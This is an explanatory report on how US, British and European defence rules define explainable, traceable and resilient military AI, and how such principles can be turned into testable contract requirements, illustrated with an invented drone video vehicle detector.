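# Explainability and resilience requirements for military AI systems: how testing and record-keeping are meant to meet them

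## What do militaries mean by explainable and resilient AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance imagery, steer vehicles, plan supply and draft text. Several defence ministries have promised that their staff will understand the AI they field and that it will handle problems. The usual shorthand for these promises is "explainable" and "resilient" AI. Explainability is the ability to give a person a usable account of why a system produced an output. Resilience is the ability to maintain essential functions during a disruption and recover afterwards. Most public documents on the subject come from the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since 2025.

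An AI model is the component that turns inputs into outputs using patterns learned from data. An AI-enabled system is the whole product built around one or more models, including sensors, software, networks and operators. The system can fail even when the model is sound, for instance because the video reaching the model is corrupt.

### Why reading the code does not help

In hand-written software, a programmer writes the rules. A vehicle detector might contain a line that counts any hot rectangle over three metres long as a vehicle. If the detector mistakes a hot tin roof for a vehicle, an engineer can find that line and change it. In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the model learns a procedure from them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems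 Guidebook* (2025).

Most such models are long formulas with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Training software repeatedly measures the error in the final output, calculates which direction each weight should move to reduce it, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters and language models billions. The code that runs the finished model mostly multiplies and adds, and it can be identical in a good model and a bad one. The fault is then in the weights, and usually no single weight represents "roof" or "truck".

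With many modern machine-learning techniques, nobody can learn why a model gave a particular answer by reading the program. Diagnostic tools can recover partial reasons, and a Pentagon guidebook recommends them. Its statement that, with these techniques, "a human cannot know why an ML model gives the answers it does" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

Failures of learned models are also harder to predict than those of conventional systems. An aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. They also know that voice links degrade sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most learned models, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes occur. A model can perform badly in scattered cases among ordinary conditions, and a change too small for a person to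 notice can flip its output. Success on two similar images is therefore weak evidence that the model will succeed on a third that lies between them.

### One frame of video, from camera to targeting cell

In a hypothetical system, a drone films a road and a model draws a box around each vehicle in the video. A human analyst accepts or rejects each box, and accepted ones go to a targeting cell, the staff who develop and check possible targets. Problems can enter along the system's data flow, which is the path from sensor through model to display, decision and storage.

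When a drone's camera captures a frame, it turns light into a grid of pixels, and haze or automatic exposure may already have reduced a truck in shadow to a black patch. The drone attaches a time and its own position to the frame, which come from separate instruments. If the instruments' clocks disagree by half a second and the drone is flying at 50 metres a second, the recorded position is off by 25 metres.

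An encoder then compresses the video to fit the radio link by discarding fine texture that people hardly notice but the model may have relied on. When jamming or bad weather makes the link drop data, the decoder on the ground may fill the gaps with pieces of earlier frames, so that a vehicle remains on the screen after it has driven off.

Next, software shrinks the frame to the size the model accepts. Reducing the frame's width from 1,920 pixels to 640 shrinks a truck 30 pixels long to 10. The model produces many candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the software discards those below a cut-off and merges those that overlap. If a truck scores just under the cut-off, later records won't show that the model scored it unless somebody chose to store the rejected candidates.

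The display draws the surviving boxes, perhaps without their scores, and the analyst accepts one. The system records the analyst's reasons only if the interface has a place to enter them. It converts the box to map coordinates using the aircraft's position, the camera angle and a terrain map, each with its own error. It then sends the cell a short message giving the vehicle, place and time, which may not include the picture. An archive keeps the compressed video for a while, but an update may replace the model during that time, and the new model can give a different answer for the same frame.

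In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) considered a model that mislabels an object missing from its training data, and a targeting decision based on that label. The committee concluded that aircraft must record sensor data in a form suited to retraining and send it back. But it noted that commercial tools are designed for a constant high-bandwidth connection, which forward units often lack in a crisis. The image that would show what went wrong may therefore never be sent at full quality.

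Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began by finding objects in drone video, is one of the committee's few examples of AI in a major Air Force programme. Engineers added it to an intelligence system already in the field, outside the usual acquisition process. Engineers who add AI this way have to fit its record-keeping around a data flow designed for something else.

### The official definitions

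Four terms with overlapping meanings describe what people can find out about such a system. Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow how the model itself reaches its outputs. Explainability concerns the whole system and requires only an account that somebody can use. Traceability means that people can follow an output back through the data, model version and human actions that produced it. Transparency means that information about the system is available to a named audience. In the invented example, an on-screen note that the model often errs in deep shadow helps explain a mark, and a stored chain of records from the mark's map coordinates back to the original frame makes the mark traceable.

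Official documents draw these boundaries differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US civilian standards agency NIST, links transparency to what happened, explainability to how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, rather than explainability, to why it reached that decision.

Two defence documents published five months apart differ more widely. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. Developmental testing, by contrast, looks for faults during design. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists desirable properties and suggests metrics. It is hosted by the European Defence Agency, the European Union's body for military cooperation.

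| Term | DoD manual | European list |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | No glossary entry | Ability to explain how a system determines its output; also covers where the data came from |
| Interpretability | No glossary entry; a phrase in the text describes how far humans can interpret the model's decisions | Near-synonym of comprehensibility, explainability and understandability |
| Traceability | Relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documents | Capability to track data and events from development to decommissioning |
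| Transparency | No glossary entry; the word appears in the definition of "traceable" | Communicating appropriate information to those concerned |
| Robustness | No glossary entry | Keeping the intended level of performance under any circumstances |
| Resilience | No glossary entry; "reliable" includes withstanding errors and recovering quickly | Recovering operational condition quickly after an incident |

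The manual's glossary covers the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), which explains some of the gaps. Traceability is the more serious problem, because the two documents define it differently. A contractor could meet much of the American definition with training courses and model and data cards, which are short documents stating what a model or dataset is for, how developers made and tested it, and its limits. It would not need to log individual outputs. The same contractor could satisfy the European definition with complete logs that nobody on the staff understands. Two allies who write "traceable" into a joint contract may therefore expect different things from it.

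The empty cells are a smaller problem than they seem, because the Department of Defense manual still requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected performance envelope. Testers must also consider robustness against hostile inputs. But if they have to measure robustness without a definition, they must choose one themselves, and their choice changes the result.

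Robustness generally means how little performance falls when inputs or conditions change. Suppose the invented detector finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in clear air and 85 in dust. It has failed by the European wording, as any detector eventually would. The Pentagon's developmental testers define robustness in their guidebook as avoiding unacceptably poor performance whatever the input. By that standard 85 may be tolerable, but the tester must also look for conditions in which the detector finds nothing, such as a particular angle of sunlight. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) emphasises responding appropriately to inputs outside the intended design. A British tester might show the detector a harbour and check whether it labels the boats as trucks or flags the scene as outside its design.

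On resilience the documents agree about recovery and disagree about what comes before it. NIST includes withstanding the adverse event, or degrading "safely and gracefully" when that is necessary. The British definition is managing and recovering from failure. The TAID Working Group measures resilience by mean time to recovery (MTTR), which is total recovery time divided by the number of incidents. With mean time to failure (MTTF) this also gives availability:

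availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

A system that runs for 99 hours between failures and takes one hour to restore is available 99% of the time. These measures suit a computer service whose users notice when it stops. But an object detector can fail while it is still running. In a dust storm, for example, it might keep drawing boxes but miss half the trucks, and no downtime would be recorded. Recovery time is therefore of little use for a learned model unless someone can notice the failure.

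The vocabulary was still unsettled in late 2026. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, argued that unreliable data and a lack of common definitions hinder the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do. That ranking is debatable, but the trouble with "traceable" suggests they are right that the lack of common definitions causes practical problems.

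### Who needs the explanation

The UK Ministry of Defence requires project teams to identify each group that deals with an AI system and work out how much that group needs to understand, and these groups want quite different things.

The operator, here the analyst, may have a few seconds for each mark. A useful explanation shows what in the picture led the model to make the mark and whether the model tends to err in such conditions. A commander has to decide whether to use the detector tonight, over this terrain. Error rates from comparable conditions and a plain list of situations to avoid help with that decision, but a coloured overlay on one truck does not. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, asks whether a commander needs to know how each node of a system connects. A commander probably doesn't need to know this to decide whether to use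 the detector.

Testers need much deeper access: the model, its training data, and a way to rerun the model with altered inputs. An accident investigator needs the exact frame, model version and settings, and what the screen showed at the time. A lawyer wants to establish what people knew and whether relying on the system was reasonable, so the test results the commander had read matter more than the model's calculations.

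The public can check almost none of this directly. People outside the armed forces need to know what the systems are for, who is responsible for them, and whether anyone independent has seen the evidence. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, towards a military's own operators, from external transparency, towards other states and outsiders, and finds that militaries are much more willing to offer the first. Militaries have a good reason for secrecy, since an enemy could use details of how a system works to interfere with it. A published list of the conditions in which the invented detector fails would inform voters, but it would also help anyone who wanted to hide a truck.

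### Record, reason and proof

Much confusion about explainable AI comes from failing to distinguish between a record of what happened, an explanation of why the model behaved as it did, and proof that the system works.

The basic unit of the record is the decision record, which links one output to its inputs, model version, settings and the operator's response. Provenance adds the data's earlier history, including where it came from and what people or software did to it. If a model mislabelled a roof as a truck, even a complete record would show only which frame went in, which box came out and who accepted it, not why the model made the error.

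To explain why a model produced an output, engineers mostly rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards. One common kind is a heat map over the image. For each pixel xᵢ, the software estimates ∂s/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the model's score s would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels with the largest values. The map shows where the model is sensitive, but not whether it is responding to a wheel or to the shadow beside it. Another method fits a simpler, readable model to the outputs of the opaque one. Marijan points out that such substitutes are approximations, and cites scholars who call the result an "ersatz understanding".

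Proof concerns performance over many cases. NIST, following an international standard, defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The evidence comes largely from a test harness, software that runs the system on controlled inputs, scores the results and records everything so that others can repeat the test. Testing should include an independent dataset, which testers withhold from the developer, and red-teaming, in which authorised people try to make the system fail. Because this proof is statistical, it can establish how often the detector errs on dusty roads without explaining any particular error.

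The UK Ministry of Defence largely accepts testing as a substitute for explanation. It accepts that explaining an individual decision in human terms may be impossible, but holds that testing can still establish the overall level of risk, and that this is what matters when deciding whether to use a system. The main objection, given in the Department of Defense guidebook, is that test cases are few compared with the possible inputs, so a model can do well on them by luck, and that people who rely on the model need assurance that it gets its answers for the right reasons.

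If all the test footage for the hypothetical detector came from desert tracks, where every moving vehicle trails a plume of dust, the model might learn to detect plumes instead of vehicles. It would then pass the tests but miss most of the traffic on a paved road. A heat map highlighting the dust might have warned the testers before the detector was used. The British position seems sound as long as test conditions resemble those of use. It weakens the more they differ, and in war an enemy has a strong incentive to make them differ.

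Test results also go out of date. Conditions drift, meaning that the data a system receives, or its performance, changes after testing. Retraining also changes performance, and the Pentagon's testers say nobody can generally predict by how much. Developers often remove diagnostic instruments before fielding a system, but the guidebook suggests keeping them despite the added weight, power use and cooling. Failure analysis, which means reconstructing a failure, finding its causes and changing the system or its use, requires the data those instruments capture. It also requires the model version in every decision record, so that investigators can tell which test results applied to the faulty mark.

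## What do current military rules require?

The rules on keeping such records and explaining AI outputs come from documents that vary widely in how binding they are. In the United States, an act of Congress binds the whole Pentagon, and officials can waive it only if the act allows it. A presidential memorandum binds the agencies it addresses until a president withdraws it. The Pentagon's own directives, instructions and manuals rank below these. Staff must follow them, but the department's leaders can rewrite or waive them. Guidebooks are only advisory. Most US government guidance and rules on explaining and testing military AI are in these lower-level documents, which apply to contractors only through their contracts.

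### From five principles to a testing manual

The Secretary of Defense adopted the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. "Governable" means that a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves. Together with "reliable", it covers most of what people mean by resilience. "Traceable" is the closest to explainability. The Pentagon's current glossary defines "responsible" almost circularly, as exercising appropriate judgment and care "in a responsible manner", so a tester could not fail a system on that wording.

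DoD Manual 5000.101, in force since 9 December 2024, sets more specific duties for testers. It applies to every military department, combatant command and defence agency, including their secret programmes. Its duties fall mainly on programme managers, who run the purchase of a system, and on operational test organisations.

The test organisations must evaluate interpretability, users' ability to predict the system, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. For the invented detector, a tester might show analysts fifty clips, ask them which vehicles the detector will miss, and compare their answers with the vehicles it does miss. The manual does not prescribe such a method or set a pass mark. Its other requirements are firmer, though most are incomplete.

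| Subject | Duty under the manual | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data cards | Every test strategy must include both | Another paragraph asks for such documents only "as necessary" |
| Withheld test data | Testers must keep back a dataset that shares no example with the developers' data | The dataset may be entirely synthetic |
| Drift | Testers must enable "timely detection" | No time limit |
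| Monitoring after deployment | The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests | The manager chooses the criteria |
| Return to an earlier version | Testers must support monitoring and control of the fielded system, with this as one example | No express duty on anyone to build the capability |
| Access to the model | Testers work with the programme manager to get training data, weights and settings into the contract | The result depends on the negotiation |

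The rule on withheld data is the most useful of these. Developers and testers share an ordinary test dataset so that both score the model the same way. The independent dataset, which is withheld, must contain examples both like and unlike the training data. A detector that had learned to find dust plumes would probably do well on the first dataset and badly on the second, if the second included paved roads. Under the manual, the independent dataset should also grow over time, because a fixed one covers less and less of what the system encounters.

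The record-keeping duties mostly concern tests. Test plans must show how data and model versions have changed, and testers must document unexpected outcomes. But no clause requires a fielded system to store a decision record for each output. If the hypothetical detector marked something wrongly, an investigator could learn which version had passed which test but might not be able to find the frame the analyst saw.

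### What the manual excludes, and whether it still applies

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The stated reason is that test procedures for these techniques are not yet mature, and the Pentagon promised to update the manual when they are. Test plans must still allow for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Generative systems are still subject to the Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing and its separate manual on software testing, both issued the same day, but not to this manual's requirements on interpretability and withheld data.

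The update had not appeared by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals in force, had entries as recent as 10 July 2026 but still showed 5000.101 with its original date, no change and no related memorandum. Related rules did change. The list includes a new manual on cyber testing from February 2026, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records an April 2026 change to the instruction that governs how most programmes buy their systems.

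A manual that has not been amended may still not apply to a particular programme, because the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for systems on that office's oversight list. A list of manuals would not show these exceptions.

The developmental testing guidebook, which the change log dates to 27 February 2025, explains why models fail and how to diagnose failures in more detail than the manual does. The guidebook suggests keeping diagnostic instruments in place when a system is fielded, but this is only guidance, so a programme that removes them breaks no rule unless its contract says otherwise.

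### The extra gate for weapons

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Department of Defense has a separate policy for these weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which binds the department and aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and developers must verify the system and test it realistically, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported. The directive also calls for controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand, a much weaker requirement than an explanation of why the weapon chose a target.

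The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is distinctive in requiring senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exception applies. It also requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside the original approval. This rule is hard to apply to a learned model because retraining changes only the weights, so an engineer could argue that the algorithm is the same even though the weapon now behaves differently. Whether retraining counts as a change to the algorithm is a matter of judgment under the directive.

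The hypothetical detector would not need a senior review, because an analyst decides on every mark and other people choose the targets. It would need one if a contractor connected it to a munition that attacked whatever the detector marked. The directive does not apply to attacks carried out purely in computer networks, because it excludes cyber capabilities.

Certain high-ranking officials may waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised as a loophole left over from the 2012 version of the policy. The organisation also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The policy may have discouraged weapons that would need review, or its exceptions may have been broad enough to cover every programme.

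### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership issued an AI strategy that amended none of these documents but changed the conditions under which staff apply them. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models from private companies, improve so quickly that the Department of War (2026) considers it unacceptable to work with ones that are months old. It describes military AI as a race, to be won by giving operators tools, gathering feedback within days and updating faster than an enemy can adapt. It counts two decades of combat data and a strong private AI sector as American advantages, but considers the data useless if developers and operators cannot access it. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

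This point has some merit, even for resilience. If an enemy learned to paint trucks so that the invented detector missed them, a force that could field a corrected model within a week would recover much sooner than one that needed a year of approvals. But somebody would still have to check thoroughly that the correction had not made the detector worse at finding unpainted trucks, because the effects of retraining are so hard to predict.

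The strategy is unclear about such checks. It calls for eliminating "blockers" and lists data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. This could mean removing obstacles to testing or removing testing itself as an obstacle. The second reading seems more likely, at least for tests that take a long time, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

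To deal with the blockers, the under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. Manual 5000.101 is non-statutory, so in principle the board could excuse a programme from evaluating interpretability, writing model cards or withholding test data. It could not waive the federal law that bars major weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they complete initial operational testing, but a software tool like the invented detector would rarely be large enough for that law to apply. The strategy does not order the waivers to be published. The under secretary also oversees the office that wrote the developmental testing guidebook and approves developmental test strategies for some of the largest programmes, and so is now responsible for both speed and early testing.

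The strategy also sets a target of having the latest frontier models in use within 30 days of public release, whether or not military testers have seen them before release. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange this with suppliers, and it is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. A project called GenAI.mil is meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to such models at all classification levels. The fastest schedule therefore applies to generative models, which the AI testing manual does not cover.

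The strategy also redefines "Responsible AI". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it rules out models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. It orders benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days and "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts within 180 days. This makes speed and objectivity, but not explainability, primary purchasing criteria. The word "interpretable" occurs only once, in the description of a project on deterrence.

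The strategy neither mentions nor revokes the five principles of 2020, and the manual still requires testers to evaluate systems against them. For details, the manual refers testers to a toolkit managed by the Chief Digital and AI Office, and the strategy orders that office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new approach. The office could therefore change what testing against the principles involves without revising the manual.

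### Memorandum 11

Five months later the president put more emphasis on testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single suppliers, and again argues for speed. The memorandum also requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and orders agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

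The memorandum defines all four terms. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is demanding, because the invented detector, built for desert roads, would have to maintain some level of performance over a harbour. The memorandum does not set that level. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

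The memorandum does not define explainability, interpretability, traceability or transparency. An officer who noticed that the detector was missing trucks and switched it off would have controlled it in the memorandum's sense without learning why it failed. That may be enough for the officer at the time, but the engineers who have to repair the detector need to know the cause.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance, including malfunctions and attacks. This is the closest the memorandum comes to a full account of resilience, but the term does not appear in any of the public orders. It might appear in the classified annex that the memorandum provides for.

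The order left much of the detail to later documents. It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which contains the 2023 rules on senior review, by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard test methods to the White House by 3 October. Officials would review these methods before any publication and classify them where appropriate, so outsiders may never see the methods for the most sensitive systems. A test range for national security AI depends on funding from Congress.

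The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The purpose is to keep suppliers from cutting off a tool during a conflict. The rule could also help testers, because an undisclosed change to a model makes earlier test results unreliable. The approval requirement is in tension with the 30-day target, because reviewing a change properly takes time.

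Memorandum 11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's October 2024 policy, along with its guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the new policy into contract requirements, and thinks the revised weapons directive could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Contract terms would matter more to suppliers than the memorandum itself, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

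### What Congress has added

Congress can set requirements that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive, and it has begun to do so. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team from several of its offices and to produce a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework is not due until mid-2027. If one new model is released each month, well over a dozen could reach military networks between the January strategy and that date.

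In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the fiscal year 2027 defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported a committee's approval the following month. The bill is not binding until both houses pass it and the president signs it. Even then, a rule about who has authority over force would not by itself require anyone to explain or record a model's output.

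### Britain leaves the judgment to risk owners

The British counterpart, JSP 936, binds all Ministry of Defence staff, from a system's early research to its disposal. It covers much of what the American manual excludes. Its scope includes, for example, reinforcement learning in command systems, language models in personnel work and object detection in surveillance. It does not cover low-risk office tools or predictive text.

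Project teams must work out how much each group needs to understand about the system and design it to make that understanding possible. Systems must also be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The amount of evidence required depends on how heavily users will rely on the system. Throughout the system's life, the risk owner, who is accountable for the risk, decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The risk owner for the hypothetical detector might accept a few hundred test clips if analysts used it to count traffic, but demand thousands, from many places and seasons, before its marks went to a targeting cell.

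Letting owners decide whether the evidence is sufficient suits a technology whose dangers depend heavily on how people use it. A fixed pass mark would be too strict for the traffic count or too lax for the targeting. However, two owners can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, and an owner under pressure to field a system has an interest in approving it. The ministry requires owners to understand any considerable uncertainty and tell everyone involved in the operation about the risks. This makes a weak case harder to hide, but an owner can still accept one.

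In British policy, "must" marks a duty and "should" marks good practice. Staff must label digital systems that contain AI, and any document or image made with AI must state that it was. The short message that the invented system sends to the targeting cell would therefore have to state that AI helped produce it. But it is only good practice for project teams to record why they chose AI over an existing technology, even for components with major risks, and to identify other sources of information that an operator could consult.

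The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that many of the supporting tools are still in development. In its cover note, the ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A separate provision allows tailoring, after a risk assessment, where a requirement is impossible to meet for a particular application. The British rules cover more kinds of AI than the American manual, but they leave more room to field a system before it meets every requirement.

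### Europe's advice and the military exemption

The European Defence Agency has issued nothing comparable. Member states do not have to adopt the TAID Working Group's list, which would become binding only if a ministry wrote parts of it into national policy or a contract.

The AI Act of 2024, the European Union's binding law on AI, does not apply to AI systems that are sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. These systems are therefore exempt from requirements closely related to explainability and resilience. The Act requires high-risk civilian systems to have automatic event logs, information that lets users interpret the output, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness.

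The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the maker of the hypothetical detector also sold it to a border police force, the Act would apply to that use, and the detector could well count as high-risk. The maker would then have to build logging into the police version. An army buying the same product could ask for those logs at little extra cost, but the Act would not require it to.

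## How does a principle become a requirement that a system can fail?

The American, British and European rules set no pass mark for explainability, so the programme that buys a system has to write any pass mark into a specification or contract. The TAID Working Group expects defence ministries to do this by including measurable properties in the technical specifications for AI systems.

Suppose the specification for the invented detector reads only "the system shall be explainable". The contractor could deliver a heat map, a forty-page manual or a line of text under each mark, and a tester who found it useless would have no grounds to reject it. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, tells testers to check, "if applicable", whether users can appropriately understand how the system produces its outputs and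 what they mean, but the toolkit sets no threshold for this. Testers also have the harder job of confirming that the programme has turned its concepts into measurements that make sense for the intended use.

### The parts of a testable requirement

A testable requirement specifies a user, a task, the conditions, a measure, a threshold and the evidence that will determine whether the system passed. If any of these is missing, the buyer and the contractor can later disagree in good faith about the result.

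Different groups need different explanations, so a requirement has to name its user. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, make the same point about tests of trust in AI. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, list what a requirement for explanations in civilian software should specify: who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form, in how much detail, and how anyone will verify it. They advise writers to use measurable criteria and avoid words such as "appropriate" and "user-friendly". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, with its "appropriate levels" of human judgment, would not meet that standard, though a policy covering every weapon can hardly be so exact.

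Careful wording doesn't guarantee that a requirement can be verified or that it measures the right thing. Obaidi and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to check draft requirements against the guideline. Developers found one of the requirements that engineers wrote with it especially hard to implement. It called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", but didn't name the confusing parts or give a way to verify the improvement. The guideline also leaves out correctness, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement reflects what users need.

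American programmes commonly set two numbers for a performance requirement, a threshold (the minimum acceptable value) and an objective (the desired value). Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) lists both as part of a programme's formal baseline. The numbers should come from the mission. In the invented example, whether missing one truck in ten is tolerable may depend on whether another drone covers the same road an hour later. The TAID Working Group proposes that buyers assess risks before the critical design review, when the detailed design is settled, and attach a metric to each risk to check whether the remedy worked.

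### Four requirements for the invented detector

The requirements below are invented, including their thresholds.

| Requirement | User and task | Conditions | Measure and threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Analyst looking for vehicles | Clear imagery; haze | Share of vehicles marked: at least 90% in clear imagery, 80% in haze | Results on withheld video |
| Recovery | Analyst resuming work | Video link lost, then restored | Time until detection returns to 90%: at most 20 minutes | Timed trials with staged link failures |
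| Traceability | Investigator reconstructing a mark | Any output of the fielded system | Share of outputs for which the source frame, model version and analyst action are recoverable within one hour: at least 99% | Timed retrieval of a random sample |
| Explainability | Analyst deciding when to rely on the detector | Same clips, with and without the explanation | Gain in predicting the detector's errors: at least 10 percentage points | Controlled experiment with analysts |

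The detection requirement is the most familiar. Its measure is recall:

recall = vehicles marked / vehicles present

A test harness can calculate this from video in which people have labelled the vehicles. Somebody first has to define haze, perhaps by visibility in kilometres, and decide whether a truck that appears in 300 frames counts as found if the detector marks it in only one. The clear and hazy results must also be kept separate. If nine-tenths of the vehicles in the test appear in clear air, a detector that finds 95% of those and only 60% in haze has a combined recall of 91.5%, which looks like a pass. The invented requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that drew boxes over the whole picture could have perfect recall.

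The TAID Working Group's mean time to recovery can hide a slow recovery. Nine recoveries of five minutes and one of two hours average 16.5 minutes, so the hypothetical system would meet a 20-minute limit on the mean but fail the same limit applied to every incident. Recovery time is also measured only from when the link returns, so the requirement doesn't limit the length of the outage. An analyst can't tell on an empty road whether detection has returned to 90%, so testers would have to replay video with known vehicles.

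Traceability is fairly easy to test. Someone from outside the development team draws a sample of outputs, asks for the records and times how long they take to arrive. If the invented system makes 10,000 marks a day, though, the remaining 1% could be a hundred untraceable marks, and if these cluster around link failures, they may be the ones an investigator wants. The requirement also applies only to outputs. A truck that the detector missed produced no output, so the system could score 100% and keep no record of its misses.

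### The analyst is part of the measurement

Analysts who can predict the detector's errors know when to check its work, which is a large part of what an explanation is for. This is a good reason to choose the fourth invented requirement, but that requirement is much harder to test than the other three because the score measures how the analyst and the detector perform together.

Even the measure is awkward. If the detector is right on 90% of clips, an analyst who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time, and a gain of 10 points would require perfection. A fairer score gives equal weight to errors and successes:

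score = ½ × (share of errors predicted + share of correct results predicted)

On this scale, always predicting success earns 50%.

Then there is the number of analysts. Suppose that, on a set of clips of which half contain errors, analysts score 60% without the explanation and 70% with it. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, gives:

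n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353 predictions per group

This assumes that the predictions are independent, but predictions by the same analyst tend to resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of predictions per analyst and ρ measures the resemblance. With 50 predictions per analyst and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, so the trial needs about 42 analysts in each group. Even a trial of that size would show only that the explanation helps by some amount. If the true gain were exactly 10 points, the measured gain would fall below 10 about half the time, so the contractor would need a larger true gain to be confident of passing.

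Using the same analysts in both conditions would reduce the number, but analysts who have seen the explanation remember what they learned from it about how the detector behaves, so they can't easily go back to working without it.

Because the threshold is a difference, a contractor could also game the requirement by making the plain display worse, so the contract has to specify the display the comparison group uses. If analysts already predict 95% of cases correctly, no explanation can add 10 points, and the system fails because its users know it well. The same software might pass with a new class of trainees. A contractor could reasonably object to being paid according to the skill of people it neither chose nor trained.

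These difficulties make easier tests attractive. A buyer might require only that every mark come with an explanation, but a generic sentence about vehicle shapes would satisfy that. Or the buyer might require that 80% of users say they like the explanation. But people tend to agree that they want an explanation when asked, because they don't think of the drawbacks, which Obaidi and colleagues describe as a "why-not mentality". Experiments with users have also found that liking an explanation is different from performing better with it. These tests are still worth running to catch missing or illegible explanations, but they can't show that an explanation helps.

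### What the published methods measure

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) describes a measure of trustworthiness that MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, developed with the Pentagon's developmental testers. Programme offices break top-level requirements into "derived requirements", and a 14-item checklist measures how rigorous these are. The items include whether users helped to develop the requirements, whether there are provisions for logging and for replacing the model, and whether the requirements prioritise interpretable and explainable models.

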